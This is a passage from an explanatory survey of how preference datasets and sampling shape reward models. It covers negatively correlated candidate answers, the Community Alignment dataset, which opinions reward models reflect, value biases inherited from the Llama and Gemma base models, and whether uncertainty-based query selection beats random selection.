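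In one case, prompt steering towards survival values, the smaller model scored lower on the new answers (43%) than on the originals (49%). Several methods also reached about 60% on survival values with the original answers, so Zhang and colleagues' statement that standard methods fail on such data is a little too strong.

The DPO comparison is more convincing than the GRPO comparison because it used the same penalty for drifting from the original model, β, for all three kinds of answer set. With GRPO, the team gave many of the models trained on ordinary answers a stronger penalty to stop them from collapsing into refusals. For survival values, β was 0.4 with PRISM's answers but 0.1 or less with the new ones, so some of the gain could come from the weaker penalty. The fairest test also holds the source of the answers constant, because PRISM's came from older models with a length limit. When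 the same Llama model wrote both sets, DPO's score for traditional values rose from 49% with independent sampling to 81% with negatively correlated sampling.

### What the training experiment leaves open

The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results. Zhang and colleagues defend this by saying they were testing whether a model can learn the judge's preference, whatever it is, and the design works for that purpose. But the judge compared replies on only one value. A human rater who mildly prefers religious replies may still pick a secular one because it is shorter or kinder, so a dataset of human choices would need more comparisons to teach the same preference.

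The evidence for negatively correlated sampling also covers only two value scales. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that failure on two major scales is enough to show that ordinary candidates are inadequate, but that success on those two doesn't guarantee the method will work on others. The instruction leaves what counts as diverse up to the model, so a value that the model rarely associates with a topic may still never appear among the candidates.

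People can help find such gaps. Before the main survey, the team recruited about 200 people per country on Remesh, a platform where users write answers and vote on one another's. Participants could describe a better reply when none of the options suited them, and they wrote their own preferred replies to four further prompts. This is slower than picking from a list, but it's one of the few ways raters can ask for something no model produced.

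Because Bradley–Terry training follows a Borda count, adding religious replies to every query might also reorder two secular ones.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, a rater chose among three negatively correlated answers and one ordinary answer. In later turns, all four answers were negatively correlated. The team told raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what they thought the company might value.

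At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts in this dataset, whereas most earlier datasets have only one rater per prompt. Researchers can therefore see how raters disagree about the same answers. The median rater made 67 comparisons, enough to look for consistent personal tastes. Raters explained their choices in 44% of comparisons.

The raters are less representative than the survey participants. They came through a data-labelling company, which paid $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. In India, 69% were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The team selected 2,215 raters whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly match national targets, but it couldn't balance education. In the full US group, 77% had completed post-secondary education or gone on to graduate study.

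### Who writes the prompts?

Prompts limit raters in the same way as candidate answers, because a preference about grief can't show up in a set of travel questions. Llama generated the shared prompts in Community Alignment from a list of uses such as itineraries and career advice. The instructions it was given excluded mental and emotional health, physical health, politics and human rights, among other subjects. The grieving user's message, which Zhang and colleagues use to explain the problem, would probably not have appeared in this part of the dataset.

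Raters could make up for that with prompts of their own. The team invited them, in the same words PRISM had used, to raise something that mattered to them, such as religion, family or politics. But the topics then depend on who takes part, as PRISM's conversations showed. And if each rater writes a different prompt, a developer can't easily tell whether two raters disagree or just asked about different things.

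Shared prompts make it possible to see where raters disagree, but they may describe situations that aren't the raters' own. A rater who has never lost a close relative might choose the most eloquent reply to the grieving user, while one in mourning might want the shortest. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their survey, in which no raters judged answers to questions they had asked themselves. Including both shared prompts and raters' own, as Community Alignment does, seems a sensible compromise.

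In longer conversations, a rater's first choice can also limit the later ones. In PRISM, participants picked the opening answer they liked best, and the model that produced it then generated all the candidates for the following turns. For example, a participant who picked a model for its friendly greeting would then see only that model's answers about abortion.

### Does the language matter?

Two thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, whereas PRISM is 99% English. The language can affect what the candidate answers say as well as who can read them. In the 21-model test, answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned less strongly towards secular-rational and self-expression values than answers in English did, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

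When Zhang and colleagues asked a small Llama model to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, the English version praised inclusivity and civic engagement, while the Hindi version stressed free access, accuracy and saving time. A developer could use this difference by generating answers in several languages and translating them into the rater's own. The researchers mention this idea but didn't test it.

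Collecting ratings in a language doesn't reach everyone who speaks it. Community Alignment's instructions were in English, raters had to write their explanations in English, and the labelling company screened them for some knowledge of English. This excluded Hindi speakers who knew no English, although they could answer YouGov's survey.

### What different datasets can measure

Researchers can check what a dataset covers before paying anyone to rate it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, divide the making of a comparison into three steps:

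P(prompt) · P(answers given the prompt) · P(choice given the prompt and answers).

The first two steps determine the *measurable* preferences, the ways in which paired answers differ. The third step reveals the *expressed* preferences, the differences that predict people's choices.

To find them, the team turned each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such lists into a few recurring patterns, represented each pair with about four of 32 possible features. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second model checked it on 300 further pairs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. The features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance, so they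 account for much, but by no means all, of what raters respond to.

PRISM and Community Alignment measured different kinds of preferences, although both used the same wording to invite raters to talk about their values. PRISM's paired answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as luxury versus budget travel or optimism versus criticism. Movva and colleagues think the likely reason is how each project generated its candidate answers. The datasets also differ in their prompts, raters and language models, so the comparison is only suggestive. It covers only English conversations, which leaves out two thirds of Community Alignment.

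### What raters in each dataset preferred

The expressed preferences also vary, and sometimes contradict each other. The table gives examples from four datasets, measured as the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. LMArena is a website where visitors enter any prompt and vote between the answers of two unnamed models.

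| Dataset | Raised the chance of winning | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Giving advice without first asking questions (+7) | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting (−14) |
| PRISM | A neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps in place of advice on mindset (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |

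Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on LMArena and in a set of Reddit comments, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often pool several such datasets to train one reward model. The source of each comparison then becomes hidden context, meaning that it affects which answer is preferred but isn't included in the model's input.

This comparison across datasets relied on a language model to decide which answer showed more of each feature, and another model might have decided differently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) had different models apply the same written principles to pairs of answers. The models agreed on which answer a principle favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% within a single model. Small differences between datasets therefore mean little, though a reversal in direction is harder to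 dismiss.

Because many raters in Community Alignment made dozens of choices, Movva and colleagues could estimate how much individual tastes vary. On average, raters marked down replies that offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details. But if tastes follow a bell curve, as the analysis assumes, about 11% of raters prefer such replies. The preference differed by political orientation (p ≈ 10⁻¹³). These results are better evidence of stable differences in values than the survey's 41% figure, and obtaining them required candidate answers that differed in whether they offered reflections or practical details.

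### Users' own conversations

Collecting prompts from real users, as OpenAI does, removes the need to guess what people ask. On LMArena, users supply both the prompts and the votes, so the people who ask for something also decide whether the model should have provided it. Movva and colleagues found that answers that lost because they refused had often correctly turned down toxic requests, and that users had voted for the unsafe alternative.

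A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on a safety benchmark where guessing would score 25%. Reversing the 1,000 votes that counted most strongly against refusals raised its score to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other skills. Reversing a vote is a drastic form of what Coyne calls extension, since the developer keeps a user's prompt but replaces the user's judgement with its own. There's a good case for doing this with requests to cause harm, but the same technique would work just as well on votes about religion or politics.

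The penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment is a different problem. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. They also note that 75% of the raters place themselves in the centre or on the left, which makes hostility to environmentalism an unlikely explanation.

Negatively correlated sampling may be responsible, because a model that has to show diverse values in every reply will sometimes bring them up where they don't belong. Similarly, if raters keep rejecting unwanted mentions of prayer in answers about packing a suitcase, the reward model may learn to score religious content lower everywhere, including in a reply to a grieving believer. To prevent this, developers need queries in which faith is relevant to the prompt and only some candidate answers mention it.

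## Whose opinions do finished reward models reflect, and where do they come from?

A reward model can score any text, including the options of a survey question. Researchers can therefore compare a finished model's scores with the answers that different groups of people gave, even without seeing the model's training data.

### Reading opinions from scores

The computer scientist Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, starts by having the reward model score each option as an answer to the question. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

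share of an option = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the options).

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The last step is to measure how far these shares are from each group's real answers.

One of the questions, from a Pew Research Center survey, is how likely people think robots or computers are to do their type of work within 30 years. The numbers below are invented.

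| | Definitely | Probably | Probably not | Definitely not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| Share calculated from the scores | 30% | 45% | 20% | 5% |
| People under 30 | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| People over 65 | 15% | 30% | 35% | 20% |

Because the options have a natural order, Elle uses the Wasserstein distance. This is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. Elle can calculate it from the running totals, which are 30, 75 and 95% for the reward model and 40, 80 and 95% for people under 30. The totals differ by 10, 5 and 0 points, so the distance is 0.15 steps. The largest possible distance is 3 steps, so the agreement is 1 − 0.15/3 = 0.95. For people over 65, the distance is 0.60 steps and the agreement is 0.80. Elle then averages the agreement over many questions to get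 an overall figure for each group. When the options have no order, Elle uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which treats all options as equally far apart.

The result depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If we divide all four scores by four, the ranking stays the same, but the shares flatten to about 27, 30, 25 and 17%. Agreement with people under 30 falls to 0.84, and agreement with people over 65 rises to 0.91. The reward model now looks closer to the older group only because that group's answers are more evenly spread.

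### Seven reward models and sixty groups

Elle tested seven open reward models on 493 survey questions with answers from 60 overlapping groups of Americans, and on the ratings in PRISM. Overall agreement with PRISM participants ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for one of OpenAssistant's three models. Agreement varied more between reward models than between demographic groups. OpenAssistant's models alone ranged from 0.833 to 0.930, about half of the full spread. They have different base models and sizes, and the project may also have changed the training data between versions.

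The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, varied less between reward models. Elle measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the groups in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On the survey questions, the correlation averaged 0.67 over all pairs of models. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens. On PRISM, the correlations were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the trait.

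The correlation for citizenship is less informative than it looks because it compares only two groups, so each pair of models either agrees or disagrees completely. An average of 0.05 means that five of the seven models ranked the same group first. For men and women, the correlation of 0.43 means that six of the seven did. If all seven models had picked at random, a split at least that uneven would still occur one time in eight. The correlations for income and age, which compare more groups, are stronger evidence of a shared pattern.

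The reward models best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People earning less than $30,000 also ranked high, while people with extreme political views and members of some religions ranked lower. These rankings don't mean that Southerners rated the training data. They also reveal little about the size of the differences, because a group can rank first by a tiny margin.

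Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups by changing the prompt. One version added a short self-description, such as "I was born as a female", another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third included a question about the trait with its answer. Most models agreed better with the target group without these additions, though the differences were statistically significant but tiny, with effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15. A developer who wants separate scores for different groups therefore can't rely on naming the group in the prompt, and probably needs comparisons made by members of each group.

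The models' stereotypes followed a less consistent pattern. In one test, the model scores possible answers to questions such as who planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Beaver didn't give that kind of answer the highest score on any of the test's questions, while the smaller of OpenAssistant's two Pythia models strongly favoured it. Agreement with a group's survey answers therefore doesn't show how a reward model will treat text about that group.

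### Why language models gave a different answer

The survey questions came from OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 questions that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* from 15 Pew surveys. They used it to test nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and measured the models' opinions by the probabilities of the answer letters, such as A or B.

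Models trained without human feedback were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate political views, which resembles Elle's result for reward models. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and well-paid people. The table compares the original GPT-3 with one of these later models, using the same kind of agreement score as the example above.

| Group | GPT-3 (davinci) | Trained with feedback (text-davinci-003) |
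|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The later model agreed less with every group in the table, but the drop was smaller for rich and liberal people. Santurkar and colleagues point out that these groups resemble the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had degrees. They add that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated the data for its commercial models.

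The contrast with Elle's result has several possible explanations, the simplest being that the two studies tested models trained on different data. The opinions of AI21's feedback-trained model stayed closest to those of lower-income people, so not all language models shifted towards richer groups. A tuned language model also reflects more than its reward model, because it depends on its starting point, the examples it learned to imitate and the penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour.

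The measurement itself could also produce the contrast, because two models can prefer the same option and still appear to represent different people if they spread probability differently. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of the probability on one option, which made it look like a caricature of its closest groups. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. In the robot example, a model that put all the probability on "probably" would agree more with people under 30 (0.78) than with people over 65 (0.70). A model that scored all four options equally would agree more with the older group (0.93) than with the younger one (0.78).

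Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that this problem explains much of the earlier result. They gave 43 language models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that the models often favoured whichever option was labelled A. When they averaged over different orders of the options to remove this bias, the answers moved towards an even split. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

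A model that spreads its answers evenly will look closest to groups whose answers are also evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern on OpinionQA's surveys too. The poorest income group had the most even answers, and people over 65 had the least even of any age group. This may help explain why OpenAI's models matched people over 65 badly. The absence of older raters at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation, because Santurkar and colleagues found the same poor match in models with no human raters.

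Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the shift towards liberal and educated groups could also come from biases in how models answer multiple-choice questions. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that their results held when they changed the order of the options, so the two teams disagree about how much of the shift is real. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared ways of getting survey answers from language models and found that how well the answers matched those of individual people depended strongly on the method.

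Nobody seems to have tested whether evenness also explains Elle's ranking of groups. It could explain why seven reward models put the groups in a similar order, if all seven gave fairly flat scores. The high rank of people earning under $30,000 fits this explanation. A direct check would be to add an eighth "model" that gives every option the same score. If the poorest and least educated groups still came first, the ranking would be weak evidence of what the real reward models had learned from raters. Until someone does this, Elle's result is better evidence that reward models differ from one another than that they favour Southerners.

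### Scoring every possible word

Another way to find out which values a reward model encodes is to score every possible short answer to an open question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored each token in the model's vocabulary as the complete answer. A token is a word or piece of text that a model handles as one unit. The reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. Sorting the scores gives each model's exact highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, without sampling answers or choosing a temperature.

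The developer Skywork trained reward models on Gemma and Llama base models with the same comparisons. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how differently they ranked tokens. Some other patterns probably came from the comparisons. Several reward models gave low scores to words for gay, Black and Jewish people, perhaps because training against harmful answers led them to associate these words with abuse.

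A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), measured the difference between base models using lists of words that psychologists had already sorted by meaning. One list contains words such as "success" and "freedom" for *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals. The other contains words such as "love" and "friends" for *communion*, relationships with other people. The team tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

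When prompted for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing, so they can't be explained by each family giving certain words high scores whatever the prompt.

The Llama models' preference for agency words is only relative to the Gemma models. On average, the Llama models' ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words (about relationships) and 2.3 agency words (about individual goals), compared with 5 and none for the Gemma models.

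### Tracing the difference to the base models

Most of the Gemma reward models in this comparison had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama ones had more than 8 billion, so size could have caused some of the difference. To look for its origin, Christian and colleagues measured how likely the underlying language models were to produce 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama again ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions that came before them. The difference therefore existed before either company tuned its model on instructions or human preferences.

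The team also compared the two families with the idea behind DPO, which treats a change in a language model's probabilities as a hidden reward. Suppose Llama were a tuned version of Gemma. The reward that would have produced it depends on

log(Llama's probability for a token / Gemma's probability for it).

This ratio can be huge for junk tokens that both models almost never produce. If Llama gives a token a probability of one in a million and Gemma one in a trillion, the log ratio is 13.8, although no user would notice the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which makes the junk token's value almost zero. If Llama gave "Love" a probability of 10% and Gemma 60%, the weighted value would be 0.35 × log(0.1/0.6), or about −0.63, which would put the word near the bottom of the list.

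To check the method, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". All ten ranked at the top by the weighted ratio between the original and altered models. When they compared small versions of Llama and Gemma, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion. The gap generally grew with size, so it doesn't look like a fault limited to small models.

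### The same comparisons on different base models

For a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same comparisons, Bradley–Terry loss and training settings for both. They ran the token search on copies saved every 1,000 steps to see how the gap between the two models changed during training.

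One pair of reward models, a Gemma model and a Llama model, was trained on about 77,000 comparisons collected by Skywork. The gap between how they scored agency and communion words was widest at the start and narrowed as the Gemma model's scores for agency words and the Llama model's scores for communion words rose. But about a third of the way through training, the rankings settled and the gap stopped closing. At 16 comparisons per step, that was after roughly 51,000 comparisons, before the models had been trained on the whole dataset once.

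The team then used a different collection, Unified Feedback, to train pairs of reward models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons. The gap was smaller with more data, while the source of the comparisons made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma takes at least about 100,000 comparisons. The estimate is rough because it comes from a handful of training runs and covers only two kinds of word.

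It also doesn't carry over to every base model. A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, preferred communion words even more strongly than the Gemma one. During training on Skywork's comparisons, its distance from the Llama model didn't shrink and may have grown. After training on more than 100,000 comparisons from the other collection, it still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models.

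Some reward models from other developers still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the base model's values too. The result therefore shows that the amount of data is not the only thing that matters, but not that ordinary training would leave a large gap with that much data.

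These experiments tested single words, so it is unclear how far their results apply to the full answers people read. Two reward models that disagree about "Freedom" and "Love" might still agree on how to score two replies to the panicking presenter. Christian and colleagues argue that single words are informative because the earlier study found similar patterns in the best answers that were several tokens long. They did not tune language models with their reward models to see whether users would get different advice. The controlled runs also used only small models, and a large one might need more or fewer than 100,000 comparisons.

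The controlled runs started from models that Meta, Google and Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. Measurements on pretrained models suggest that the difference between Llama and Gemma began before this tuning, but the tuning may have strengthened or weakened it. A new reward model can therefore inherit the judgements of raters hired by the company that tuned its starting model.

### Changing only the raters

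Replacing only the raters changes just one source of the reward model's values, and with little data the base model may hide the change. This example treats the base model's leaning as 20,000 earlier comparisons, of which only 40% favoured the gentle reply to the presenter. A real network doesn't average its experience this neatly, but the arithmetic shows the problem. The two rater pools below are the earlier 60% and 30% mixes, which favour the gentle reply 62% and 41% of the time.

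| New comparisons | Combined rate with the first pool | Combined rate with the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 47% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 58% | 41% |

With 10,000 new comparisons, the reward model favours the brisk reply whichever pool of raters the developer hires, because there are too few ratings to outweigh the base model. With 100,000, the choice of pool determines which reply it favours. An experimenter who used only 10,000 might wrongly conclude that the choice of raters doesn't matter.

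Representative samples of raters are expensive, so they often produce small datasets. A panel of 1,000 raters who make ten comparisons each would supply 10,000, fewer than the smallest amount in Christian and colleagues' experiments. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons, well above their rough threshold, but these cover many subjects, so far fewer may test a particular value.

This suggests deliberately collecting comparisons about the values on which base models differ. If raters chose directly between a reply that stresses independence and one that stresses relationships, far fewer than 100,000 choices might be enough. Christian and colleagues leave such remedies to future work, so nobody knows how many comparisons this would save.

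Researchers who compare groups of raters should at least train the same base model for every group, then repeat the comparison on other base models. Ali and colleagues did something similar when they averaged the effect of men's and women's labels over seven language models. If changing the raters has an effect with the same sign on Llama, Gemma and Qwen, that effect is much less likely to be a quirk of one base model.

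However, repeating the experiment doesn't remove what the base models have in common. The starting model can also influence the result through the drift penalty during tuning. A developer who builds both the language model and the reward model from Gemma may therefore reinforce Gemma's leaning twice, through the penalty and through the reward model's scores. Building the reward model on a different family would avoid this, but it would bring in that family's values, which the raters didn't choose either.

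## Does choosing queries by uncertainty beat choosing them at random?

A small set of ratings may not outweigh the base model's influence, so a developer who can afford only a few thousand wants each one to improve the reward model as much as possible. Uncertainty-driven selection aims for this by scoring every query in the pool for uncertainty before raters see any. Random selection skips this step, and in experiments since 2017 it has been harder to beat than the theory suggests.

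### How much one comparison can teach

Suppose raters judge the same two replies n times, and each time pick the first with probability p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard error of the estimated score gap is about

1 / √(n · p(1 − p)).

The information in one comparison is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. A hundred comparisons give a standard error of 0.20 for an evenly split query and 0.33 for a 90/10 one. The developer would need about 278 comparisons of the 90/10 query to get the same precision as 100 of the evenly split one.

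The simplest selection rule, *uncertainty sampling*, follows from this. It picks the queries whose predicted p is closest to 0.5. Some versions rank queries by predictive entropy, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at p = 0.9. With two possible answers, ranking queries by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by p(1 − p).

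Choosing queries by uncertainty saves a limited share of labels. If the predictions p in a pool are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p(1 − p) averages 1/6, or about 0.167. Choosing only exact ties (p = 0.5) would raise the average to 0.25, which is 1.5 times as much information per label and would save a third of the labels. Bigger savings have to come from choosing pairs by how their responses differ.

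### Which differences a query tests

In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Liu and colleagues point out that learning the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression on x, the difference between the two answers' features. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) · xxᵀ to a matrix M, which records how much the data reveal about each weight. *D-optimal design* picks the query that increases the determinant of M the most, because a larger determinant leaves a smaller range of plausible weights. This is the query with the largest value of

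p(1 − p) · xᵀM⁻¹x.

The second factor is large when the two answers differ in a way that earlier comparisons have hardly tested.

Suppose there are two features, length and warmth. The data so far contain 25 units of information about length and 1 about warmth, so the determinant is 25 × 1 = 25. An evenly split query whose replies differ by one unit of length raises it to 25.25 × 1 = 25.25. A 90/10 query whose replies differ by one unit of warmth raises it to 25 × 1.09 = 27.25. Uncertainty sampling picks the query about length, while D-optimal design picks the one about warmth.

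This matters most for rare differences. In the earlier example, only 100 of the pool's 10,000 queries compare a religious reply with a secular one, so a random selection of 1,000 would include about ten of them. D-optimal design could select most of the 100 if the features distinguish religious replies from secular ones.

### Uncertain models and divided raters

A prediction near 0.5 can reflect rater disagreement (aleatoric uncertainty) or *model uncertainty* (epistemic uncertainty). More data would remove only the model uncertainty.

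To tell them apart, researchers often train an ensemble, which is a group of reward models that differ in their random starting points or in the sample of comparisons they learn from. The *expected information gain* measures how much a rating should reveal about which members are right:

gain = H(average of the members' predictions) − average of H(each member's prediction).

The table applies this to two queries, each scored by four members.

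| Members' predictions | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

If all four ensemble members predict a 0.5 chance that a rater picks the first reply, one more rating can't favour any member over the others. If two members predict 0.05 and two predict 0.95, one rating is strong evidence against half of them. When the rater picks the first reply, for example, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the two members that predicted 0.95 from 50% to 95%. Uncertainty sampling would treat the two queries as equally useful because the average prediction is 0.5 for both.

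A common shortcut for measuring disagreement is to count the members' votes. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the disagreement as v(1 − v), where v is the share of members that favour the first answer. This score ignores how confident the members are. If four members give the first answer probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51, they split two against two and get the maximum score of 0.25, the same as members at 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95. The variance of the probabilities distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.0001 in the first and 0.2025 in the second.

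Even the full formula can miss a useful query. If all the members started from the same base model and have seen too little data, they may all predict 0.5 because none has learned anything yet. The formula then gives a gain of zero, and the software skips a query that could have improved their predictions a lot.

Picking many queries at once causes another problem, because the value of a query depends on the labels the ensemble has already learned from. In the example with a gain of 0.71 bits, once a rater has picked the first reply, a near copy of the query offers only 0.17 bits. A developer who sends raters the 100 highest-scoring queries in one batch may therefore pay for many labels that provide largely the same information.

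### Early experiments

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They showed raters the pairs of clips on which predictions from an ensemble of reward models varied most. They called this rule a crude approximation and found that it impaired performance in some tasks. They wrote that a system would ideally choose queries by their expected value of information.

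Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe that result as an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. They then tested the idea on language models, using about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Software repeatedly drew 16 of these comparisons at random and revealed the rater's choice for the one it scored as most informative, until it had revealed 4,096 choices.

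Over five runs, none of three methods for choosing queries led to significantly better predictions of held-out choices than random selection did. The methods were uncertainty sampling, variance between ensemble members, and Thompson sampling, which picks a member at random and follows its highest score.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human raters with a reward model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the true probability behind each simulated choice, so they could check whether the ensemble members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. They suspect that the members made similar mistakes because they all came from one pretrained model. For uncertainty sampling, they instead suggest that rater disagreement varied so much between queries that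 it obscured model uncertainty.

The data were also so noisy that a better choice of 4,096 comparisons had little room to show a benefit. Even after training on all the comparisons, a reward model of the size used in this test matched raters' choices only about 62% of the time, and guessing would have matched them half the time.

### A rule that picks confident predictions

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, reported better results with DPO, where the language model being tuned also supplies the scores. They compared random selection with three rules:

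- **Entropy** picks prompts for which the language model might write many different answers. The software samples eight answers and averages the negative logarithm of their probabilities.
- **Preference certainty** picks the pairs with the largest gap between the two scores, |r(A) − r(B)|.
- **The combined rule** makes a shortlist of prompts by entropy, then picks the pairs with the largest score gap.

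This entropy measures how unsure the model is about what to write, which is different from the entropy of a rater's choice. A model may be unsure between versions that would please people equally. The calculation also sums the log probabilities of all the words in an answer, so it probably favours prompts that call for long answers.

The team tuned two models of about 800 million parameters, one to continue film reviews in a positive tone and one to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied all the labels and judged the results, comparing the reviews with the untuned model's answers and the summaries with human-written ones. The table shows win rates averaged over nine runs.

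| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Preference certainty | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

With 128 labels, the rules performed about the same. That makes sense for preference certainty, because DPO's scores measure how far the model has moved from its starting point, so all the gaps between scores are zero before any tuning. On reviews, preference certainty's lead shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 points at 768.

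Preference certainty works surprisingly well given that it does the opposite of uncertainty sampling, choosing queries where p(1 − p) is small. Muldrew and colleagues argue that a model learns most when it is confidently wrong. The size of each correction is 1 minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice, so a prediction of 0.95 produces a correction of 0.05 if it is right and 0.95 if it is wrong. A prediction of 0.5 always produces a correction of 0.5. The confident query therefore produces a larger correction on average only if the model is wrong more than half the time.

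The team did find many confidently wrong predictions among the comparisons the rule chose, which is plausible early in training. Another possible reason is that answers with very different scores tend to differ in more ways, so each comparison tests more features and GPT-4 can judge it more reliably.

### Random selection on newer models

The most direct challenge comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tuned four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B). The models generated new answers throughout training, and the researchers chose pairs of answers either at random or by an active rule, using the same number of labels for each method.

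Oh and colleagues call the active rule uncertainty-based, but this describes only its first step, which picks the prompts with the highest entropy. The second step picks the pairs with the largest score gap, a measure of preference certainty. Muldrew and colleagues, who proposed this combined rule, recommended using preference certainty alone because adding entropy took more work and didn't help consistently. Oh and colleagues didn't test that simpler version.

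The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each. Reward models or GPT-5 family models labelled the pairs. The model that labelled the pairs also judged how often the tuned model's answers beat the ones it gave before preference tuning.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Each average covers three runs.

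| Judge | Combinations where random selection won more often |
|---|---|
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 0 of 3 |
| DeBERTa, an older and weaker reward model | 7 of 9 |
| Skywork, a strong open reward model | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 of 6 |

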